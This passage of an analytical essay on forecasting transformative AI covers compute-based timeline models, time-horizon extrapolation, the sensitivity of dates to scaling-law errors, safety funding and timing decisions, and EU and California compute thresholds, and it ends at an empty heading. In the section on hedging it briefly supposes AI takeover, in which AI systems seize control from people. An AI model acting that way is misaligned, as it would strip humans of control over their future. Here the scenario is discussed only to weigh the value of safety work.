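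nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model depended on very little. With continued exponential growth in computing power, developers eventually reach any requirement, even the evolution anchor's, so the forecast was mostly an assumption that Moore's law would hold. Alexander's reply is that every forecast needs background assumptions, and that the calculation still shows when the requirement is met if they hold. Moore's law has not been the weak point so far. But nostalgebraist also complained that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the assumption that mattered most.

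In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research made the related criticism that the model's range of dates was too narrow because it used single values for the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline. Hobbhahn's revised version, which assumed faster algorithmic progress, gave a median of 2036. Cotra had by then moved to about 2040. Alexander suggests that using ranges for those rates from the start could have shown how much the forecast depended on them.

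### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the compute required from pretraining loss rather than from a comparison with brains. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A model's excess loss above this minimum measures how far its predictions are from the true patterns in human writing. As this excess shrinks, the model's writing becomes harder to distinguish from a person's.

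Imagine an ideal judge who has to decide whether a person or the model wrote a passage, starting from even odds. For a passage by a person, each token provides evidence equal, on average, to the excess loss. To be 90 per cent sure, the judge needs odds of nine to one, which takes $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ units of evidence. The number of tokens needed is therefore about

$$n \approx \frac{2.2}{L - L_{\min}}.$$

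If the excess loss is 0.01, the judge needs about 220 tokens, or a long paragraph, to tell the model's writing from a scientist's. If it is 0.0001, the judge needs about 22,000 tokens, which is more than many scientific papers contain. A model that could write whole papers indistinguishable from a scientist's should be able to do at least the intellectual part of a scientist's work. A scaling law for loss then gives the compute needed to reach that low a loss.

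The compute estimate depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. Suppose the excess loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Producing indistinguishable passages that are ten times as long then takes nearly 5 million times the compute.

This approach replaces Cotra's guesses about a brain's computation and an effective horizon with measurements of language models. However, a model can do valuable work even if its writing is recognisably a machine's, so the estimate is better understood as an upper limit on the compute required. The average loss also weights every token equally, so a decisive step in an argument counts no more than a comma. A forecast from pretraining loss alone leaves out whatever RL adds.

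### From brains to time horizons

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, approached the problem through task length. Its *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea of a horizon to Cotra's report, although METR's version measures finished models. For its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the group extrapolated METR's trend to the point where AI could code as well as the best human programmers.

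This meant forecasters no longer needed a figure in FLOP, but they had to decide what time horizon such a system would have. One adviser's 80 per cent range ran from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, or two working years. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had a range that extended to 1,200 years, because a system might need a very long horizon on METR's tasks to do a few months of real work. The adviser's median date was October 2027 and Lifland's was December 2028, while a third set of forecasters gave January 2032.

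The group's December 2025 model again includes a requirement measured in effective compute, but the group sets it by extrapolating time horizons, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The requirement is for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

If time horizons double every seven months while effective compute grows tenfold a year, each doubling corresponds to about 0.58 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about two orders of magnitude more effective compute. That increase would take two years at the same rate of growth, but 3.6 years if effective compute grew only 3.6-fold a year. A trend line drawn against dates would give about two years in both cases.

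In the model, AI can also speed up research, and each doubling of the time horizon is usually assumed to be easier than the last. Compute still matters for training and experiments, but in most simulations more than half of the remaining progress comes from software. With the new model, the group's median forecast for a system that could take over coding moved from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032, mainly because the group changed how it modelled the automation of research.

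Some early results supported the later date. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. But time horizons then began to double faster. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028.

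By August, the group was looking for alternatives to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They added two other ways to set the effective compute required, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred the uplift method. The forecaster estimates how quickly the gain in engineers' speed doubles (the gain is 0.5 if AI makes them 1.5 times as fast) and extrapolates it to the level expected of an Automated Coder.

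Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed the forecast again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, one that could replace even the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, which gave a 50 per cent chance of arrival before 2029.

The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the figures. Scores on a combined index of Anthropic's internal tests had been rising by about 15 points a year and were now rising by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. With other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, that ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase in speed by October 2026, which means AI was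 speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The group estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this. If METR is right, progress now depends partly on how useful AI is to its own developers, and forecasters can't simply extrapolate the growth of effective compute from earlier years. They can still calculate how much training compute a developer will be able to buy, but to turn that into a date, they now also need to estimate how much AI speeds up research. Much of the best evidence for this is inside the companies.

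## How errors in a scaling law become errors in a date

If a forecaster overestimates the compute requirement tenfold, the forecast date is too late by however long effective compute takes to grow tenfold. That is about 1.8 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth in earlier forecasts, and about one year at the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's figures. The same conversion works for any error measured in orders of magnitude.

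To get the requirement right, a forecaster needs a curve with the right formula, exponent and coefficient, and the curve has to hold well beyond the largest run used to fit it. Five other conditions also have to hold, and a better fit can't supply them:

- The measure of performance changes smoothly with compute and also reflects ability at real work.
- The target, such as a general agent, corresponds to a known value of that measure.
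- Developers keep the same training recipe, or change it in ways whose effect on the curve researchers can measure.
- The agent trains on enough different tasks.
- The total includes the compute for pretraining.

### The cost of a wrong constant

Extrapolation within a single game causes the smallest error. On StarPilot, Zheng and colleagues fitted a line that rises 241 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Its prediction at $10^{19}$ FLOP was 80 points too high, which corresponds to 0.33 orders of magnitude of compute (80/241), so reaching the predicted rating would take about 2.2 times the compute. That would delay the date by seven months at the slower growth rate and four at the faster one.

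This calculation assumes that the line has the right slope and is only slightly too high. On Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added 123 points, but the line predicted 224. If each further tenfold increase added 123 points, gaining another 1,000 would take 8.1 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 4.5. The error would be 3.7 orders of magnitude, or 6.6 years at the slower rate of compute growth and 3.6 years at the faster one.

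Borrowing a coefficient from another domain can cause an equally large error. Hilton and colleagues found a 2,000-fold gap in training between Dota 2 and naming digits, which is 3.3 orders of magnitude. This error stays the same however far the forecaster extrapolates.

An error in the exponent causes a larger error in the compute estimate the further the scaling law is extrapolated. The largest networks in the Procgen experiments had about $10^7$ parameters, while a brain-sized model in Cotra's forecast has more than $10^{14}$. If the best model size grows as compute to the power $e$, going from $10^7$ to $10^{14}$ parameters takes $7/e$ orders of magnitude more compute. That is 14 orders of magnitude with the language-model exponent of 0.5 and 9.2 with the Dota 2 exponent of 0.76, a difference of 4.8. For a tenfold increase in model size, the difference would be only 0.7.

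| Error | Orders of magnitude of compute | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Elo points on StarPilot | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Coefficient wrong by a factor of 2,000 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.76 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| Exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.8 | 8.8 | 15.7 | 8.5 |
| Ceiling below the target | No finite estimate | – | – |

These figures are illustrations. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their exponents literally. In their digit task, the fitted exponents depended on which part of training they used for the fit. They think careful measurement might give 0.5 in every domain, in which case the exponent errors in the table would disappear. But they also note that forecasts based on brain size are especially sensitive to this exponent, because such forecasts extrapolate so far.

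### Ceilings and floors

The last row of the table is the case where a curve levels off before it reaches the target. Many scaling laws for loss include a floor, $a$, that no amount of compute can remove:

$$L = a + bC^{-c}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = \left(\frac{b}{L-a}\right)^{1/c}.$$

If the target loss $L$ is at or below the floor $a$, the equation has no solution. If $L is slightly above $a$, the solution is very sensitive to $a$. For example, with invented numbers, if the target is 2.0 and $c$ is 0.15, raising only the floor from 1.90 to 1.95 multiplies the compute needed by about 100, which moves the estimated date 3.6 or 1.9 years later.

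The floor is also the constant that small experiments measure least accurately. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to language models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and accurately predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because the samples gave very different floors.

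They also compared two ways of arranging a transformer's layers. The curves implied that the worse design would overtake the better one at sizes beyond those tested if each had its own floor, but never if they shared one. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

Poor tuning can hide the scaling law. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, Lourie and colleagues found no usable law. One appeared with 64 combinations, but it became accurate only with 256. Small models need the longest search, because only 7.9 per cent of settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. If researchers tune too little, the smallest models will therefore tend to fall furthest short of their best. The fitted curve will then be too steep, and the estimate of compute too low. Tuning small models thoroughly takes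 relatively little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

### Broken scaling laws

A curve can also change slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for this. For a curve with one break, it is

$$y = a + \frac{b\,x^{-c_0}}{\left(1 + (x/d)^{1/f}\right)^{c_1 f}}.$$

Here $y$ is a measure of error and $x$ is compute, data or model size. The exponent starts at $c_0$ and changes by $c_1$ at the break, $x = d$. A smaller $f$ makes the change more abrupt. Each further break adds a factor of the same form to the denominator. With no breaks, the formula reduces to a power law with a floor.

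Unlike ordinary power laws, the broken scaling law can describe performance that gets worse before it improves, or that stays flat and then suddenly rises. It extrapolated better than four simpler formulas on 69 per cent of image-classification tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks. It also fitted results for agents on StarPilot and Connect Four.

However, the formula needs data from close to the break. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to add four-digit numbers, and its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had repeated every run infinitely often, they still needed data from 415 examples onwards. Running more small experiments therefore doesn't reveal a sharp break that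 lies well beyond them.

Such a break could move a date by years. Suppose that error falls with an exponent of 0.05, so halving it takes 6 orders of magnitude more compute. If the exponent rises to 0.15 at one order of magnitude beyond the largest run, halving the error takes only 2.7 orders in total. A forecaster who extended the original trend would predict a date 6 years too late at the slower growth rate, or 3.3 years too late at the faster one. If the exponent fell instead, the predicted date would be too early.

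*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to cases where model size, data, training steps and settings all change together. The extended formula gave the best extrapolation on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. It also predicted progress on a puzzle in which a network shows no visible improvement for the first few hundred training steps. But the fitted data still had to lie close enough to each break.

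### Predicting abilities from loss

Pretraining loss usually changes smoothly with compute, but a forecaster has to convert loss into ability at particular tasks, and that relationship is often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results for 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

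The conversion also depends on details that seem minor. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, which collection of training text looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on program code. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another with a slightly different set-up. Some irregularity comes from studying models with too narrow a range of losses. One study found no trend in scores on a reading test, but another that covered a wider range found one.

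The later study by Lourie and colleagues reaches a more optimistic conclusion about a narrower case. Models pretrained on the same data to equal loss have roughly equal abilities, even if they differ in size or design. In their check, both transformer designs followed the same curve on several easy tests. This is enough for choosing between designs, because the one that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding abilities with less. But the relationship does not hold when the data change, and better data have been a large part of recent progress. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) also reports that models trained with equal compute on different data perform differently on the same tasks.

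Researchers can recover some accuracy by using more information than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts task scores from the losses on individual tokens. The network outperformed standard S-shaped laws by 44 per cent on 66 tasks. The same paper notes that scores averaged over many tasks follow smooth curves even though scores on individual tasks don't. This smoothness helps little if a general agent has to pass all or almost all of its tests, as Meulemans and colleagues proposed.

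### The target, the recipe, the tasks and the total

Unlike most task scores, Elo rises smoothly but has no direct connection to the task. Human working time is easier to interpret, but forecasters don't know how much of it to require. One adviser to *AI 2027* gave a range of 16 to 4,000 hours for the time horizon of a superhuman coder. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 0.58 orders of magnitude of effective compute, that range covers 4.6 orders of magnitude. Even with a perfect scaling law, the date would therefore be uncertain by 8.4 years at the slower growth rate or 4.5 years at the faster one.

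A scaling law goes out of date when the training recipe changes. If the new recipe only lowers the compute needed by a constant factor, the forecaster can correct for it, but the size of the factor is uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.9-fold to 6-fold a year, so two forecasters updating a three-year-old law could disagree by a factor of about 30, which shifts the date by 2.7 or 1.5 years, depending on the growth rate assumed. A new recipe can also change the exponent, or improve some measures of performance and not others. Epoch AI found faster progress after 2024 on three measures but not on a fourth, so whether the old trend still seemed to hold would have depended on which measure a forecaster used.

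Having too few training tasks limits an agent's performance, however much compute is used. Suppose an agent fails on 20 per cent of new tasks because its training tasks were too alike, and the target is a failure rate of 10 per cent. More practice on the same tasks will never reach the target, and a forecaster might conclude that the method has failed. If this part of the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training tasks, four times as many tasks, comparably varied, would bring it down to 10 per cent. The forecaster therefore has to vary the number of tasks as well as the compute to find the cause of a plateau.

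Leaving out pretraining makes the estimate too low. The RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, so the two stages together used about 28 times as much as the RL alone. A forecaster who counted only the RL would predict a date 2.6 or 1.4 years too early. Leaving out the simulator halves the total for RL if the simulator uses as much compute per step as the agent's network.

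A law for agents trained from scratch is likely to err in the other direction, by overestimating the compute needed. Hilton and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million steps to reach a StarPilot score that a person reaches in a few attempts, which is about 10,000 times as many steps as the person needs. For Dota 2, they roughly estimated a gap of 100 to 1,000 times. They expected pretraining to narrow such gaps, since people can already recognise objects when they start to play.

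### Point estimates, ranges and bounds

A point estimate, such as $10^{30}$ FLOP, does not show how far off it might be. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises most methods of fitting scaling laws for giving only point estimates, because extrapolations are inherently uncertain even with more flexible formulas.

A range represents the uncertainty better if it covers all the sources of error. If errors of 3.3 orders of magnitude from the coefficient and 4.8 from the exponent were typical and independent, they would combine to about 5.8 orders rather than their sum of 8.1, because they would sometimes cancel. But forecasters can't assume that errors are independent. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, several smaller errors in Cotra's forecast pushed the date in the same direction as its large error about algorithmic progress.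 The range should also include uncertainty about the choice of formula. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent probability to a curve with a ceiling below the target can still state a median date, but not an average, and the chance of success never reaches 80 per cent.

A lower bound means only that any smaller amount of compute will not be enough, so it gives an earliest date. A scaling law for an existing method can't provide a lower bound, because another method might need less compute. If the law holds, it gives an upper bound, and so a latest date of the kind Karnofsky defended. Evidence for a lower bound has to come from failed attempts, and it weakens as algorithms improve. If the best available methods fail to produce a general agent with $10^{26}$ FLOP, those methods need more. After a year in which algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed sixfold, the same failure rules out only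 requirements below about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

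## What the estimate would change in safety research and funding

A forecast that could be wrong by several years is still useful for choosing between plans that suit timelines decades apart. Researchers and funders who write about timelines mostly consider four choices: how much effort to put into work that takes a long time, whether to study agents or language models, how fast to spend money, and how much to hedge between early and late dates.

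### Work that pays off soon and work that takes decades

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) sets out the main considerations for deciding when to do this work. (An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) Ord's reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that people know less about the form of a threat the further off it is. A researcher who starts early may therefore spend ten years on the wrong part of the problem, or on a part that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. Recruiting and correcting the direction of a field are more valuable early, because an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of labour later, and a correction helps more the sooner it happens. Ord adds, with less confidence, that some research needs an early start because it has to proceed in stages.

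Ord thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on the field's growth or direction could produce ten times as much. This depended on when AI would arrive. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he recommended a decade of recruiting, training and planning, followed by more of the research on specific risks. If AI were due in 2027, that plan would have left about three years for the research.

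*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) applies similar reasoning to projects that take five years or more. A book needs about five years to have a real effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so a book project keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. At three in five, it would keep 40 per cent. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best.

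*Timelines to what* gives the example of a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, and would then achieve 40 per cent more each year until the end of 2036, when the benefit runs out. If a year of work without the degree counts as 1, ten years without it yield 10, and eight years with it yield 11.2. If transformative AI makes all work after 2030 irrelevant, four years without the degree yield 4, and two years with it yield 2.8. The student therefore gains 1.2 from the degree if AI comes late and loses 1.2 if it comes early, and should enrol if the chance of the early date is below one half. A forecast that raised this chance from 10 to 40 per cent would make the degree much less attractive, but the student should still enrol.

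Short timelines may not rule out research that would take people decades to finish, such as work on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they should make decisions). *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that future AI systems could complete this research, and that partial progress now would help people give them better instructions. One commenter thought short timelines would still make such research perhaps ten times less useful, because the same hours could go into monitoring existing systems and because a flawed theory could mislead the AI systems. Another noted that AI companies control most of the compute, so the work might continue only if their leaders approved.

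The argument also holds only if people can trust or check what the AI produces. Under short timelines, someone who accepts the argument would therefore concentrate on stating the problem clearly and finding ways to verify a solution, and would put off engineering until AI makes it easy.

### Agents or language models

In 2021 most of the large safety projects studied language models. Meulemans's co-author Florian Dorner expected safety researchers to shift towards RL agents if the proposed experiment showed that task complexity had little effect on the compute needed. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that complexity mattered a lot. In that case, the experiment's main benefit would be to stop people from overreacting to XLand and planning only for very early dates.

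The two subjects have since largely merged, because leading agents are language models trained further with RL. An estimate could still help safety researchers if it showed how much of the training will be RL. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that current systems may be unusually safe, because pretraining on human text gives them a deep understanding of human values. A system trained from scratch to win at strategy games like StarCraft would probably be much harder to teach.

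An estimate of total compute doesn't show how much would go to pretraining and how much to RL, and that split matters for safety research. If a general agent needed a thousand times as much RL as current models but hardly any more pretraining, researchers would have good reason to study whether what a model learns in pretraining still guides it after so much RL. If the agent mainly needed better pretraining, safety methods developed on current models would be more likely to carry over.

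### When to spend money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast a funder should spend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) Their funder can invest its money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. It chooses the schedule that maximises

$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt.$$

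Here $p(t)$, the timeline, is the probability density for AGI arriving at time $t$. $Q(t)$ is the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives at time $t$. It rises along an S-shaped curve as the funder builds up research and influence. The discount rate $d$, 2 per cent a year, accounts for the risk of other disasters that would make the work useless.

Waiting lets the money grow, and spending a little every year achieves more than spending everything at once, since doubling a year's research budget adds only about 23 per cent to that year's progress. But money still unspent when AGI arrives has done little good. The best average annual spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital, came out as follows.

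| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row gives ranges because the essay's figures vary slightly between sections. The date matters most when the problem is hard. If the date is early, the funder should spend quickly because it won't have a later chance, but if the date is late, it does better to save until it can afford enough work to make a difference.

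Cook and Corlouer estimate actual spending at no more than 3 per cent a year, which is below every figure in the table. A funder in 2022 could therefore conclude that it should spend more without a better forecast, and needed one only to decide how much more. At medium difficulty, the best schedule beat constant spending of 4 per cent by 39 per cent if the median date was 2030, but by only 12 per cent if it was 2050.

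The percentages are much less certain than they look. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It assumes that the funder can't delay AGI, and it handles research by outsiders poorly, which matters more the later AGI arrives. More than half of the wealth used to set the starting budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the next month. The assumed 20 per cent annual growth in funds relied on the same wealth. With slower growth, the recommended spending is lower, though still more than funders were spending at the time.

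### How far to hedge

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. He concludes that people should plan for the whole range and give early dates somewhat more weight than their probability justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments do too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date.

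In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord recommended that people specialise by preparing for different dates, so that one person might prepare for transformative AI in 2028 and another for 2040. He gave the example of a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten.

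A commenter on *Broad Timelines* agreed that the range of dates was wide but thought most people should still focus on early ones. The commenter gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and argued that early scenarios are riskier, more neglected and easier to plan for. Work aimed at them would also remain fairly useful if AI came late, while work aimed at late dates would help less if AI came early. A related argument is that someone who prepares for an early date can change plans if it passes without such AI arriving. That argument is weaker for recruitment and training, which can't be rushed at the end.

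Forethought separates the probability of a date from leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if that date were right. For work against AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that follows if people keep control. The two authors separately estimated this value to be 29 and 54 per cent higher if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because they expect a fast, early transition to concentrate power in very few hands. By these figures, cutting the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

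Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would meet this condition. Funders probably wouldn't, because few projects could put tens of billions of dollars to good use so quickly, so Forethought advises them to aim closer to 2035. It tentatively suggests 2045 for people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover. It also says that it could have ranked the dates by value in the opposite order if it had made the same estimates on another day. A compute estimate would not help settle the ranking, because it affects the probability of each date but has almost no bearing on the leverage.

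### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose a funder can support only one of two programmes. Programme F does fast, practical work on existing systems, and programme S does slow, basic research. The numbers are invented, and the units could be any measure of reduced risk.

| Programme | Yield if timelines are short | Yield if timelines are long | Expected yield at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 4 | 7 |
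| S | 2 | 11 | 6.5 |

Without further evidence, the funder should choose F, which has an expected yield of 7. With a perfect forecast, it would choose F when timelines are short and S when they are long, for an expected yield of $(10 + 11)/2 = 10.5$. The forecast can therefore add at most 3.5 to the expected yield.

Suppose the forecast is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever case is true. If it predicts short timelines, F yields $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2$ on average. If it predicts long timelines, S yields $0.7 \times 11 + 0.3 \times 2 = 8.3$. The average is 8.25, so this forecast is worth 1.25, about a third as much as a perfect one.

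A forecast helps only if it can change the choice. The funder already prefers F, so a prediction of long timelines has to be reliable enough to make S better. If the forecast is right with probability $q$, this requires

$$11q + 2(1-q) > 4q + 10(1-q),$$

or $q > 8/15$, about 53 per cent. A forecast less accurate than that is worth nothing to this funder, even if it is slightly better than a coin toss.

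The threshold is higher for people with strong opinions. A funder who is already 80 per cent confident of short timelines would switch to S only if the forecast were more than 82 per cent accurate. The forecast with 70 per cent accuracy, which was worth 1.25 at even odds, is worth nothing to this funder.

Hedging also makes a forecast less valuable. Suppose the funder can now divide its budget, and each programme's yield grows with the square root of its share, so that half the money achieves about 71 per cent of the full result. An even split then yields about 9.55 without a forecast. A perfect forecast, with the best possible split in each case, raises this to 10.95, a gain of 1.4 instead of 3.5. Diminishing returns in safety research are probably at least this strong, and Cook and Corlouer's guess implies stronger ones. A funder with a varied portfolio may therefore need a precise date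 less than the simple example suggests.

A later extension of their model, which compared timelines with medians of 2027 and 2039, gave a similar result. A funder who was almost certain of the wrong timeline could improve the modelled outcome by roughly 20 to 40 per cent after learning the correct one and changing its spending. Shifts of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence brought little or no gain.

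Whether a scaling law can produce a 70 per cent accurate forecast depends on which dates the funder needs to tell apart. A wrong exponent can put an estimate off by several years, so it might distinguish 2030 from 2050 but would be little help in choosing between 2030 and 2035. By late 2026, many of the active disagreements were about the next few years.

It is also unclear how much such forecasts can still add. *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated*, by a policy researcher then at OpenAI, says that people originally studied timelines to inform decisions and to show that AGI was a reasonable thing to discuss, and argues that they have already had much of the benefit. *Enough about AI timelines* urges readers to spend less time on timelines and more on calling their elected representatives. A commenter disagreed, and thought that narrower ranges would be very useful. The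 commenter also said that empirical forecasts had already persuaded people in government to take AGI seriously, although most people there had still not absorbed the idea. An estimate can persuade people in this way even if it is too imprecise to change a funder's choice between F and S.

### The dispute over scaling research

The value-of-information example leaves out any harm the forecast might do. A critic in the comments on the 2021 proposal argued that it could do harm, because AI developers could also use scaling laws to decide how much to invest in scale and how much in other research. The critic thought safety researchers were becoming exponentially more capable, so losing even a little time would matter. That loss would be justified only if forecasts were accurate and people acted on them, and the critic doubted both.

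Dorner replied to the second doubt that if forecasts don't change what people do, they don't change what developers do either, so the research can't speed up AI much. He granted that equal effects on developers and safety researchers could still do harm overall. But he said the aim was to put limited resources into the right work, and he expected larger developers to take little interest in the small version of the experiment. He also doubted that safety researchers' capabilities were growing exponentially, and agreed that it might make sense to publish the results with some caution.

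Some experienced forecasters share the doubt about accuracy. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that forecasting works best on clearly defined questions, and that defining them for AI takes a lot of effort. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. A compute estimate only partly solves the problem of definition, because a FLOP is well defined but the general agent that the compute is supposed to produce is not.

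The critic also claimed that successes persuade people more than failures do. When GPT-3 or AlphaGo turned out better than expected, everyone could see that the method worked, whereas a method that fails might have succeeded with a small change. Dorner answered that if GPT-4 had been much larger than GPT-3 but no better, that would have been important evidence. The critic agreed, but thought it would still have counted for less than a success.

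Later results support the critic on this point. Agents on Craftax, models in Meta's ScaleRL experiments and OpenAI's pretraining all seemed at some point to have stalled or reached a limit, and all later improved a great deal. Anyone who had taken those disappointing results as evidence of a long timeline would have been misled. Dorner expected the 2021 proposal to show that complexity made training require a lot of compute, but such a result could always reflect a poor training recipe. To make it convincing, the experimenter would have to try many recipes, which costs more and makes finding a better one more likely.

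Dorner's argument about developers has held up less well. Meta and Google DeepMind have both since published scaling laws for RL, and developers clearly use such laws. Developers can also use them more easily than funders can. A developer planning its next training run needs a curve to hold for perhaps another factor of ten in compute, and several of these laws have predicted well over that range. A funder trying to date a general agent may need the curve to hold over many more orders of magnitude and on different tasks. The same experiment can therefore be accurate enough to help a developer but not a funder, which was the outcome the critic feared.

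However, those publications reduce the harm that one more public estimate could do. A leading company can measure scaling curves for its own models, with its own data and far more compute than an outside group has, so it would learn little from a small study in a grid world. Smaller developers could learn more, but mostly from the training recipe, such as which loss function to use or how many attempts to make at each problem. Safety researchers and funders would learn the most from the estimate itself, because they can't run large experiments and companies don't publish the figures for their best models.

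The outside researcher can therefore keep much of the benefit by publishing the compute required at each level of difficulty and leaving out improvements to the training recipe. Some risk would remain. The most useful missing measurement is how much extra compute an agent needs as its tasks become more varied, and a company deciding how many training environments to build would want to know that too. Developers already run experiments on this question, so an independent study would probably save them less time now than it would have in 2021. The study would benefit funders only if its answer were accurate enough to change what they support.

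## Compute thresholds and agreements to slow development

Legislators in the European Union and California have already acted on rough estimates of compute needs. Their laws impose extra duties on a developer once the compute used to train a model passes a fixed number of operations, on the assumption that such a model may be capable enough to be dangerous.

### The two legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk" (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in 2026, uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

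| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ operations |
| Duties above it | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep it secure, report serious incidents | Publish a report on release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| Extra duties for large developers | Not set by the threshold | With annual revenue above $500 million: publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise the assessments |
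| Compute that counts | All work meant to improve the model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes |

An earlier version of SB 53 also covered some models below the threshold. Lawmakers removed that provision to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. In September 2026 California added a system for certifying independent organisations that check AI models for safety risks (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

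Both laws count more than pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024 for three reasons. Scaling laws then described only pretraining, fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining (14 per cent in the largest case they knew of), and developers fine-tune the same model so often that regulators would have to keep remeasuring its compute. The first two reasons have weakened, because researchers have since fitted scaling laws to RL, and xAI's Grok 4 appears to have used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If a developer uses $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for each stage, the total crosses California's threshold, but pretraining alone does not.

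### Compute as a first filter

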